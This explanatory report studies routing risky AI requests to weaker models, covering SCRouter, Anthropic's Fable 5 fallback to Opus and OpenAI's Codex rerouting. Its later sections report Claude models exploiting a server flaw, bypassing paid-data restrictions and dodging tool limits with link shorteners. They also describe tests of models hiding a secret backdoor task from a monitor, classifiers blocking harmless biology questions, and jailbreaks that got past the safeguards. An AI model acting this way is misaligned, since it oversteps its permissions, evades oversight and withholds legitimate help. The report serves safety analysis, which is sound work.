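With each model at its best answer length, Foundation-Sec-8B ranked first in security and ninth in usefulness. Qwen3.5-27B, more than three times as large, ranked fourth in usefulness and ninth in security. This supports using weaker models on risky requests less than it seems to, because a rule that picked the smallest model would not have chosen Foundation-Sec-8B. Five of the 12 models are smaller, and all of them did worse on security, as did the two other models with eight billion parameters.

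Size, general capability and specialization are different things, and the benchmark shows that they need not go together. Even size can be ambiguous, since Qwen3-Coder-30B has 30 billion parameters but uses only three billion at a time. General capability is how well a model does across many tasks, which the usefulness score roughly measures. Specialization is training for one field. Cisco built Foundation-Sec-8B for security work, so the model may know more about attacks than a general model of the same size. It ranked first based on its responses to the test queries, which does not show that it lacks dangerous knowledge.

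No single model was the safe choice either. In each query category, the oracle's choices were about as spread out as an even split among 6 to 11 of the 12 models.

### Shorter answers

Qwen3-Coder-30B's usefulness score rose from 10.4% to 79.4% as the limit on its answer length increased to about 4,000 tokens. Its security score peaked at a limit of 120 tokens, where its usefulness score was 40.5%. Zhang and colleagues explain that a safe answer to a harmful request is often a short refusal, while a math problem may need a page of working.

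A length limit is thus a way to minimize capability without changing models, but part of the safety gain may be superficial. Zhang and colleagues found that security answers that were cut off were often still safe, and some may have been safe only because the model never reached the harmful part. SCRouterBench tests single messages, so it doesn't show whether this protection would last through a conversation.

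### How SCRouter weighs usefulness against security

Zhang and colleagues also built a router, SCRouter, that chooses both a model and a length limit. A small classifier first estimates *w*, the probability that a request is a security query. The router then predicts the usefulness and the security of each option's answer, and combines them:

quality = (1 − *w*) × usefulness + *w* × security

Suppose model A has a predicted usefulness of 0.90 and a predicted security of 0.50, while model B has 0.60 and 0.90. For a history question with *w* = 0.05, A scores 0.88 and B scores about 0.62, so the router ranks A higher. For a request to write malware with *w* = 0.95, A scores 0.52 and B scores about 0.89, so it ranks B higher. The ranking switches when *w* is about 0.43. Finally, the router weighs this quality score against the expected cost, and the operator decides how much cost matters.

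SCRouter selects the option with the safest expected answer, regardless of capability, so it can send a dangerous request to the strongest model in the pool. Its most important feature was predicting the two qualities separately. When Zhang and colleagues merged the two predictors, the router's overall score fell from 60.9 to 49.9 because the single predictor learned mostly from ordinary queries.

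### Ordinary routers on unfamiliar security queries

These scores measure how far a router closes the gap between random choice and the oracle, averaged over a range of costs. Random choice scores 0, the oracle scores 100, and a negative score is worse than random. The table compares the largest version of SCRouter with some of the existing routers that Zhang and colleagues retrained on the same data.

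| Router | Familiar security queries | Unfamiliar security queries | Unfamiliar ordinary queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCRouter-L | 72.0 | 47.3 | 49.6 |
| R2-Router | 39.1 | 0.3 | 32.5 |
| CARROT-KNN | 38.8 | 1.2 | 34.1 |
| RADAR (linear) | 27.4 | 19.9 | 38.3 |
| CARROT-Linear | 30.4 | −9.1 | 27.1 |
| MIRT | 17.6 | −15.4 | 25.8 |

The existing routers still closed at least a quarter of the gap on unfamiliar ordinary queries, but on unfamiliar security queries most did no better than chance, and several did worse. They had learned which models gave good answers to the security queries in their training data, and this did not carry over to new kinds of security queries.

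SCRouter held up better but also lost much of its advantage. Its classifier recognized 99.6% of familiar security queries but only 74.2% of unfamiliar ones, so it treated about a quarter of the unfamiliar ones as ordinary questions. This is a weakness in a safety measure because malicious users have good reason to write unusual requests. Attackers can also craft inputs that manipulate a router's choice of model. Zhang and colleagues call SCRouter "a cost-aware routing layer, not a safety guarantee".

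### When the weak model is the more willing one

In an April 2025 test of 50 prompts, Kassem and colleagues found that routers sent most harmful prompts to the weak model. The strong model was GPT-4o and the weak one was Mistral-7B, both long since superseded.

| Router | Harmful prompts sent to the strong model |
|---|---|
| RouteLLM, matrix factorization | 4% |
| RouteLLM, BERT | 8% |
| RouteLLM, Llama 3 8B | 48% |
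| Random choice | 50% |

Mistral-7B complied with every prompt, whether or not the researchers added a jailbreak. GPT-4o refused all the plain prompts and all those with the weaker of two jailbreaks, but complied with 60% of those with the stronger one. With the matrix factorization router, a user who entered the 50 plain prompts would have received compliant answers to 48 of them, compared with none from GPT-4o alone.

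Amazon's commercial router for two Llama models sent 69.3% of the plain harmful prompts to the stronger model, while its router for two Claude models sent only 10%.

The behavior probably came from the router's training data. Of the 48 harmful prompts that went to Mistral-7B, 45 closely resembled examples in that data. RouteLLM was trained on people's votes, and those who asked for something harmful may well have favored the model that provided it over the one that refused.

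Kassem and colleagues counted an attack as successful if another language model judged that the answer complied with the request. They did not test whether Mistral-7B's answers would have helped anyone cause harm, which is far from certain for a small model from 2023.

### Willingness and ability

A model does harm on a user's behalf only if it is willing to help and able to. Refusal tests measure willingness, and capability tests measure ability. The chance that a harmful request succeeds is roughly

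chance that the model complies × chance that its help works

Suppose a weak model complies with every request for help breaking into a company's network, but its help works only 2% of the time. A strong model complies with 10% of such requests, and its help works 60% of the time. The attacker succeeds 2% of the time with the weak model and 6% with the strong one, so the weak model is safer even though it complies ten times as often.

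The result reverses for an easy task such as writing an abusive message, which both models can do nearly every time. The attacker then succeeds almost always with the weak model and about 10% of the time with the strong one. A weaker model therefore protects best against harms that take rare skill, and may offer no protection against simple ones.

This calculation treats each model separately. But people can misuse several models in combination, so a set of models can pose more risk than separate tests suggest.

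### Four Claude models compared

Comparing larger and smaller models from about the same date helps separate the effect of capability from the effect of better training over time. Anthropic sells its Claude models in several sizes. Haiku is the smallest, followed by Sonnet and then Opus. Mythos is a more restricted line for approved users. On its Transparency Hub, a website that summarizes its safety tests, Anthropic (2026) reports how four models from September and October 2026 responded to harmful requests. It ran these tests without the extra filters in its products. The cyber results come from *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026), and Anthropic ran those tests with its cybersecurity safeguards off.

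| | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful coding requests | 84.3% | 85.2% | 81.0% | 88.5% |
| Refused harmful tasks on a computer | 82.6% | 79.5% | 79.5% | 87.5% |
| Completed multi-stage cyber challenges | 3.3% | 46.1% | 67.6% | – |

The four models were about equally willing to help with harm. The coding test has only 61 harmful requests, each run ten times, so the difference between Haiku and Opus is two requests. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 have similar overall capability, yet Mythos refused more often in both tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the report on abilities and safety tests published with the model, states that Opus 5.5 was also the most helpful of the tested models with legitimate and dual-use security work. Opus's lower refusal rate may partly reflect a choice to turn away fewer honest users.

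Training made a bigger difference than size. Haiku 4.5, released a year earlier, refused 66.6% of the harmful coding requests and 58.9% of the harmful computer tasks. Haiku 5.5 scored about 18 percentage points higher on the first test and 24 higher on the second, while the four recent models were within eight points of one another on both.

Ability varied far more. As a rough illustration, multiplying the share of coding requests each model accepted by its success rate on the cyber challenges gives about 0.5% for Haiku, 7% for Sonnet and 13% for Opus. The two tests use different tasks, so these are not real attack rates. Even if Haiku had accepted every request, its figure would have been 3.3%, still below the other two.

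Haiku is weak at hacking but less so at office work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) reports knowledge-work benchmark scores of 1620 for Haiku 5.5, 1840 for Sonnet 5.5 and 735 for Haiku 4.5. Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 for tasks such as summaries, database queries and live customer support. The principle of the least capable sufficient model depends on this combination, because a developer who picks Haiku for summaries gives up little quality and removes a great deal of offensive skill.

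### Small models above a danger threshold

The same argument is weaker for biology, because a model can be less capable than a larger one and still be able to help with a weapon. In October 2025 Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 under a lighter safety standard than its larger models because testing had found only limited weapons risks, according to the company's announcement, carried by CMSWire. A year later, Anthropic assumes that Haiku 5.5 could give someone with only basic technical training real help in producing an existing type of chemical or biological weapon. It makes the same assumption about Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5.

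Similarly, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant System Card* describes GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model, as the first Instant model that the company treats as "High capability" in both cybersecurity and biology. A company that sends dangerous topics to a weaker model, as Anthropic and OpenAI now sometimes do, therefore has to check that the weaker model falls below the relevant threshold.

Developers also tend to put lighter safeguards on weaker models. Opus 5.5 has filters that restrict some advanced biology research, and Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 do not. Pogorelec reports that Haiku's cybersecurity filters allow more defensive work than Sonnet's but still block penetration testing. Lighter safeguards are reasonable as long as the weaker model really is less able, but a user who moves to a smaller model may get fewer restrictions as well as a less skilled assistant.

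### Prompt injection

Larger models in a family often resist prompt injection better than smaller ones. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5.

The 5.5 models rank in the same order on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes. Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded in 1.0% of cases against Opus 5.5, 7.1% against Haiku 5.5 and 83.2% against Haiku 4.5. Replacing Haiku 4.5 with Haiku 5.5 would have reduced successful attacks far more than replacing Haiku 5.5 with Opus 5.5.

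Haiku's average combines very different results across tasks. The attacker succeeded in 0.2% of cases when Haiku 5.5 was writing code, 4.0% when it was using software tools, and 24.4% when it was operating a computer through its screen. By this measure, Haiku might be sufficient for a coding agent that reads untrusted files but not for one that clicks through unknown websites.

In other comparisons, contrary to the usual order, the weaker model was compromised less often. *INFUSE* (2026), an independent benchmark from October, found that attacks compromised the small GPT-5-Nano in 8.4% of runs, GPT-5 in 26.3% and the newer GPT-5.4 in 12.6%. This does not necessarily mean that GPT-5-Nano recognized more attacks. Explicit refusals were rare for every model, at no more than 1.0%, and a weak model may escape compromise because it fails to carry out the attacker's instructions. If so, an attacker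 could succeed by asking for something easier.

In Anthropic's computer-use tests, an automated attacker succeeded in 2.25% of attempts against Sonnet 5 and 2.50% against Fable 5, a much more capable model. The rate for Opus 5 was 0.18%, although Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 says that it is not more capable overall than Fable 5. Anthropic also found Opus 4.8 somewhat better at cyber tasks than the earlier Opus 4.7 but less robust in several agent settings, including against prompt injection.

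*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* concludes that a model's family and training predict its robustness better than capability does. For example, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was more robust than the older Nova 1 Premier, even though it belongs to a lighter tier.

Even these rankings depend on where the malicious text appears. An agent might read it in a tool's output, such as a fetched web page, or in the tool's description. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested the same attacks in both locations and found that the ranking reversed for 44.9% of all pairs of models. A developer who uses a single published test to pick the more robust of two models may therefore pick the wrong one for their product.

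Safeguards around the model can matter more than the choice of model. VentureBeat compared Anthropic's results from May 2026 for agents that use a web browser. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 50.7% of attempts against Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview, then the most capable of the three. Anthropic's safeguards cut the rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.5%, well below Mythos Preview's rate without them. Defences that limit an agent's tools reduce the damage from attacks that still succeed.

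### Unintended actions

Models also do harmful things that nobody asked for. The evidence on whether weaker models do this less often changed direction within a year. CMSWire reports that in October 2025 Anthropic found a significantly lower rate of misaligned behavior in Haiku 4.5 than in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, and called it "by this metric, our safest model yet". Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* notes some minor exceptions. Haiku 4.5 also gave way to prompt injection in 83.2% of cases on the later benchmark, so a model that misbehaves less often than larger models can still be among the weakest at resisting prompt injection.

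In June 2026, by contrast, the weaker model was more inclined to misbehave. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 says that the model was less aligned than the more capable Opus and Mythos models. Sonnet 5 was also poor at hiding misbehavior, with a success rate near zero in tests of acting without being noticed.

Anthropic measures that second quality by giving a model an ordinary job along with a secret harmful task, such as planting a backdoor in a computer system, and checking whether an automated monitor catches it. On one test, with the models' reasoning hidden from the monitor, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time and Opus 5.5 49%. Anthropic says Haiku's figure was low because it often declined to try, which is a matter of willingness, and because the monitor caught most of what it did try, which is a matter of ability.

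This is some of the best evidence for using a weaker model when the developer does not fully trust the model's goals. But better monitoring removes most of the advantage. When the monitor could read the models' reasoning, Haiku almost never succeeded, and the monitor almost always caught Opus too. Anthropic says its real monitors can read this reasoning.

More capable models can also be trained to stay within their limits. In a separate test of whether Opus 5.5 would leave its closed environment when tempted, it tried to cross a boundary in 1.5% of cases. Anthropic rated all of these attempts low in severity because the model only read information, stopped when it met a stronger barrier and reported what it had done.

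Outside such tests, harm can be more ordinary. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of incident, all with minimal real-world effects. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its own web tool. It also submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. A weaker model might lack the skill or persistence for the first three, but submitting a form takes almost no skill, so a small model with access to the same website could make the same mistake.

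## Claude Fable 5: sending dangerous topics to a weaker model

When Claude Fable 5 launched on June 9, 2026, it was the most capable model Anthropic had offered to the public. If someone asks it about certain dangerous subjects, a safety classifier stops it from answering, and a less capable model from Anthropic's Opus line answers instead.

### One model in two versions

In April Anthropic withheld an earlier model of the same class, Mythos Preview, from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only a small group of organizations that defend important software could use it. In June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. The same group got Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and the public got Fable 5, with all its safeguards on. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists, without the biology safeguards but with the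 cybersecurity ones.

The blogger cozypet, in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, compares these versions to permission slips. The comparison fits because the versions share the same underlying model and differ only in their permitted uses. That part of the design resembles least privilege. Capability minimization applies when a classifier flags a request and Opus handles it instead.

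At launch, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers). A separate safeguard covered work on building frontier AI models. According to Anthropic's system card, the cybersecurity check has two stages. First, a probe that reads the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. That model then decides whether to block the conversation, taking the probe's result into account.

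According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check files, search results, connected apps and Claude's memory of earlier conversations as well as the user's message. A request to summarize a security report can therefore trigger a switch because of what the report contains. An outsider might be able to switch someone's agent to a weaker model by hiding a passage about malware in a web page.

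### What happens to a flagged request

Suppose a user of the Claude app asks Fable to write a working exploit for a flaw in a web server.

1. A classifier flags the request and stops Fable from answering.
2. The app sends the request to Opus 4.8 in the same conversation. A notice tells the user about the switch, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it.
3. The app stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation. The user can switch back to Fable, but the classifier may flag the conversation again if the original request is still in it.

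Opus has its own safeguards and may also refuse. Users can turn off automatic switching in the settings. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or manually send it to a weaker model.

Developers who use Fable through Anthropic's programming interface (API) get the automatic switch to a weaker model only if they ask for it. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the API returns a refusal as a normal, successful response with a code for the category, such as "cyber". As cozypet points out, an agent that checks only for error messages will miss the refusal and may carry on as if the step had succeeded.

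A developer can let Anthropic choose the fallback model or name up to three models to try in order. Once a conversation has fallen back, the API sends its later requests straight to the fallback model for about an hour. This avoids repeated refusals, but a hard, harmless question asked ten minutes later may also go to Opus.

The price of a request depends on its subject. Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 cost half as much. The table shows the cost of a request with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, before any discounts for reused text.

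| What happens | Charge for Fable | Charge for Opus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable answers | 15 cents | – | 15 cents |
| A classifier flags a cybersecurity request before Fable writes anything | – | 7.5 cents | 7.5 cents |
| A classifier flags a biology request before Fable writes anything | 10 cents | 7.5 cents | 17.5 cents |

A biology student whose harmless question triggers the classifier pays more for the weaker model's answer than they would have paid for Fable's. Refusals triggered by the classifier were free in June. Anthropic later began charging for them in biology, distillation and frontier AI development to make large-scale probing of the safeguards more expensive. It chose those categories because it measured few false positives in them.

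### Why the fallback model differs by topic

At launch, every fallback went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic then released Opus 5. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that the model comes close to Fable 5 overall but remains behind Mythos 5 on cybersecurity. Fable 5's flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5, while flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* gives the reasons. Opus 5 can take Fable 5's biology requests because it is better than Opus 4.8 at biology but less capable than Fable 5 at the long research projects that could lead to significant risk. In cybersecurity, requests to Opus 5 for exploits and penetration testing fall back to Opus 4.8, so sending it Fable 5's flagged requests would probably just lead to a second switch.

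| Model the user chose | Biology | Offensive cybersecurity | Frontier AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | An Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | No fallback | Opus 4.8 | No fallback |

Anthropic ranks models separately for each danger and has to revise the rankings whenever a new model improves. Opus 5.5 is better at biology than Opus 5, so Anthropic gave it biology classifiers similar to Fable's. If each new model crosses another threshold, Anthropic will have to keep older models running just to answer flagged requests.

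Attempts to copy a model are a partial exception. When Fable launched, these attempts also went to Opus 4.8, but Opus 5 and 5.5 now refuse them outright. The API guide likewise recommends no fallback when a user asks a model to write out its internal reasoning, and suggests changing the prompt instead.

Anthropic has extended the approach to smaller models. Sonnet 5.5 can fall back to Sonnet 5, while developers who use Haiku 5.5 have to set up the retry in their own software. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 and again offered a restricted Mythos model alongside it. In late November, the API guide covered Fable 5 and 5.1 but did not mention Fable 5.2.

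### How often Fable falls back

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. This early figure is an average across all users. A novelist might never see a fallback, whereas Fable at first handed most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker model.

Sessions also range from one question to hundreds of steps. Suppose the classifiers flag one harmless request in 1,000, independently each time. A user who asks one question has a 0.1% chance of a fallback, but an agent that makes 300 requests has a 26% chance of at least one. Anthropic promotes Fable for this kind of long job, as cozypet notes. An agent that is flagged partway through does at least some of the work on a weaker model.

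The figure of 5% also reveals something about who gets flagged. Nobody has published the share of sessions that are malicious, so suppose it is one in 100,000. Suppose too that the classifiers flag 5% of sessions and catch every malicious one. Out of a million sessions, the result is:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Harmless | 49,990 | 950,000 | 999,990 |
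| Total | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only one flagged session in 5,000 is malicious, so 99.98% are harmless. If malicious sessions were 100 times as common, 98% of flagged sessions would still be harmless. Even a much more precise classifier would flag mostly harmless sessions. If it flagged just 0.1% of harmless sessions, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms for the ten real cases.

The main argument for answering with a weaker model instead of refusing is that harmless users lose less. Suppose an answer from Opus costs each harmless user 10 cents in lost quality, while a refusal costs $2. For each malicious session caught, harmless users together then lose about $500 with fallback and about $10,000 with refusal. Refusing would also add little protection, because anyone can select Opus directly and ask it the same question.

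Anthropic's definition of "false positive" is narrower than the one used in this calculation. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines it as a classifier firing on content outside the range it is meant to catch. That range includes dual-use research, such as growing a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. If a classifier flags a vaccine researcher's question about virology, it has worked as intended, even though the researcher means no harm. Anthropic can therefore measure few false positives in biology even if nearly everyone flagged is innocent.

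### Complaints and revisions

Some early flags were clearly errors. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to Opus the day after launch, though Fable answered it normally soon afterwards. Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, as calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". The software engineer Osmani described them as "real friction".

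Anthropic had expected this. Its head of product management, Dianne Penn, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Anthropic sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made this safety margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model, and later argued that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

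The cybersecurity classifier soon became stricter. Amazon researchers got past the safeguards and had Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12 the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone.

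Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced their return on June 30, with a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

Anthropic's own tests cast doubt on how much this improved safety. Opus 4.8 and several other less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. When Haiku 4.5 can do a task, moving the request from Fable to Opus doesn't reduce the help an attacker gets. Blocking the technique might still be useful if someone could adapt it to harder tasks, but the reported examples did not show any ability unique to Fable.

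In biology, by contrast, Anthropic announced an update on August 7 that had reduced fallbacks to Opus by about 85% in its testing. It had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should catch, describing harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable can now interpret lab results, explain symptoms, help with schoolwork and assist doctors with more clinical tasks.

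The 85% reduction applies to fallbacks in biology, so the overall rate did not necessarily fall from 5% of sessions to less than 1%. The figure also doesn't measure how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses. Anthropic said it had verified that the classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research, but gave no figure. Fable still sends many requests about virology, toxicology, and drug and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic advises professional biologists not to rely on Fable.

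### The safeguard that users could not see

The safeguard on frontier AI development initially worked differently. Anthropic worried that Fable would help other companies build powerful AI systems without comparable precautions. When the safeguard detected requests for work such as designing AI chips or the infrastructure for training large models, Fable still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made the answer worse without telling the user.

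The original system card, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, listed three methods Anthropic could use: altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it answered, or applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that this safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The 0.03% figure can't be compared directly with the 5% of sessions that involved a fallback, because it covers only this safeguard and is a share of traffic, not sessions.

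The disclosure was on page 13 of a 319-page document, and researchers who found it were angry. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research, which would increase its lead. Other critics warned that academics could no longer trust their tests of Fable, because a poor result might reflect the hidden limits.

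Anthropic reversed the policy within two days and apologized, in a statement reposted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It had reasoned that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, whereas a hidden one could be aimed more narrowly and released quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic now considered choosing the hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, like flagged requests on cybersecurity and biology, although the company warned that users might see more false positives.

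The change made the limit visible but did not remove it, and Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category altogether. A weaker answer can be sufficient for some purposes, but users can judge this only if they know it is weaker. An engineer who sees that Opus wrote an answer can check it more carefully or use another company's model. When the limit was hidden, the engineer might have spent days building on bad advice.

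### Whether Opus gives attackers less help

The design depends on Opus being less useful to an attacker than Fable, and there is good evidence of this for some cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic's system card compares Opus 4.8 with Mythos 5, whose results show what Fable could do without its classifiers.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a working exploit for a flaw in the Firefox browser | 8.8% | 88.4% |
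| Share of the stages completed towards exploiting the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome | 40% | 78% |
| Finds a flaw in open-source software and uses it to write to the program's memory, or does better | 18.2% | 32.4% |
| Reproduces a known vulnerability from a description | 78.1% | 83.8% |
| Score on virology questions with images | 0.47 | 0.56 |

How much protection switching to a weaker model offers depends heavily on what the attacker wants to do. In the Firefox test, Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts and Opus 4.8 in 22. Opus often gained partial control of the program but could rarely turn this into a full exploit. However, the two models were nearly equal at reproducing known vulnerabilities, and in virology both scored more than twice the experts' average of 0.22.

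Opus 4.8 will often complete simple attacks for someone persistent enough, so Axios went too far in reporting that it lacks the reasoning ability to complete high-risk requests. Anthropic built an automated attacker that tried to get models to carry out short, mostly simple hacking tasks, rephrasing and starting again whenever a safeguard blocked it. The attacker succeeded on 57% of the tasks with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Anthropic had chosen tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually do, so the difference reflects Fable's stronger safeguards rather than less ability.

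The switch also protects only against requests the classifiers catch, and they may catch an attack late. In the Chrome test, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. If a jailbreak succeeds, Fable answers instead of the weaker model. Within hours, the UK's AI Security Institute found a way to get answers to individual questions about hacking. About two days later, it could sometimes get Fable to carry out several steps of an attack, but not to complete long tasks reliably. In a public contest, about 100,000 attempts against similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 produced only two successful jailbreaks, each limited to one fairly simple task.

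The evidence for biology is thinner. Anthropic states that Opus 5 cannot help a malicious user as much as Fable can, but its August announcement included no test results to support this. The system card for Fable 5 describes trials in which experts used the model to plan hypothetical attacks. In the chemistry trial, seven chemists used Fable and three had only the internet. The trial therefore tested whether Fable helps more than a search engine does, but not whether it helps more than Opus 5.

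A direct test would be to give one group Fable without its safeguards and another group Opus 5, then have both plan the same kind of project. If the groups did equally well, the biology fallback would be inconveniencing researchers without any safety benefit. It would also help to know how many flagged users Anthropic confirms as malicious and what they get from Opus after the flag.

### Limiting by danger and limiting by need

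Fable's system and the principle of the least capable sufficient model both use weaker models, but their defaults differ. Under the principle, a task goes to a weak model unless it needs a stronger one. Anthropic runs Fable's system with the strongest model by default and switches to a weaker one when it suspects danger, regardless of what the task needs.

| Request | Likely choice under the principle | Fable's system since August 2026 |
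|---|---|---|
| Correct the spelling in an email | A small model such as Haiku | Fable |
| Explain a routine blood test | A small or mid-sized model | Fable |
| Update a program with 50 million lines of code | Fable | Fable |
| Design the shell of a virus for gene therapy | Fable | Opus 5 |

The two rules lead to different models for the first request because correcting an email is easy and harmless. Fable's system doesn't send harmless requests to a weaker model, so the strongest model handles a job that almost any model would get right. If Fable has a small tendency to take unintended actions, the user is exposed to it for no benefit. Fallback guards against misuse, but for most requests it doesn't reduce the risk from the model's own goals.

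They disagree about the virus shell for the opposite reason. Designing one is hard, and in Anthropic's tests Mythos-class models were better than specialized protein models at predicting which altered shells would assemble. A gene therapy researcher may therefore need Fable but get a weaker model that is not sufficient. Anthropic addresses this by verifying users. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organizations access to its most capable models, and a similar program for cybersecurity relaxes some restrictions for defenders. These programs consider who is asking and why, which can't be determined from a request's difficulty or subject.

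A developer could combine the two rules by choosing the weakest model that is good enough and then excluding any model too capable in a dangerous subject. The spelling correction would go to Haiku, and the virus shell request would not go to any model until the researcher had been verified. Some requests would have no acceptable model, as with the hard limits in RADE.

For now, it is up to Fable's users to match the model to the task, and they usually do it to save money. Osmani passes on a suggestion from Anthropic's developer account to have the cheaper Sonnet 5 do the work and call Fable only for advice, so most of the tokens are billed at Sonnet's rate.

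## OpenAI's Codex: rerouting suspected cyber misuse

OpenAI began moving suspicious requests in Codex to a weaker model four months before Anthropic launched Fable 5 with its fallback to Opus. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands for software developers. OpenAI's system could also move a whole account to the weaker model, and at first OpenAI did not tell users about the switch.

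### Why GPT-5.3-Codex got extra safeguards

GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5, 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets safeguards according to a model's dangerous abilities. A High model removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests.

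Codex already restricts its agent by default, giving it no network access and letting it change files only in the current project. These limits protect the user from a careless or manipulated agent, but they do little to stop a malicious user, who can lift them. To deal with misuse, OpenAI had to limit who could use the model's hacking ability.

### How a request reached GPT-5.2

1. A fast classifier decides whether an exchange is about cybersecurity. OpenAI set it to catch at least 90% of such content.
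2. A second, slower model reads whatever the first one passes on and assigns it to a risk category. Low-risk dual-use work includes ordinary security education. High-risk dual-use work includes complex exploits and large-scale scanning. Harmful actions include stealing credentials from someone else's system.
3. Codex sends some of the high-risk traffic to a less capable model, which at launch was GPT-5.2.
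4. Flags also count as strikes against the account. OpenAI can then warn the user, restrict the account's access to advanced cyber abilities, or suspend it.

*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a blog post summarizing OpenAI's documentation as of April, describes account-level rerouting. After an account was flagged repeatedly, all its requests went to the weaker model until the user verified their identity or the restriction expired.

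OpenAI tested the second model on deliberately difficult examples, including borderline cases and attacks that an earlier version had missed. The model caught 77.8% of the restricted prompts, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were restricted. It caught 88.8% of the agent's restricted answers, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were restricted. Error rates in everyday use could be quite different. OpenAI accepted many false positives in order to miss fewer attacks, but noted that they give reviewers more to read and can delay the discovery of real attackers.

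Skilled attackers could avoid the fallback. Testers working with OpenAI found six jailbreaks that got past the second model on all six sample requests. The UK's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to write a single message that worked on about 78% of a set of prohibited requests when allowed up to 200 tries. thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, approved of the precautionary High rating but argued that the safeguards depended mostly on being inconvenient to get around.

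### How much weaker GPT-5.2 was

OpenAI's system card gives mixed evidence on whether GPT-5.2 was worse at cyberattacks. The evidence includes tests by the security lab Irregular and OpenAI's own simulated attacks on a network, in which a model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts.

| Test | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's network scenarios, all 15 | 47% | 80% |
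| The 11 scenarios that both models attempted | 64% | 91% |
| Irregular: network attacks | 100% | 86% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 80% | 72% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 53% | 53% |

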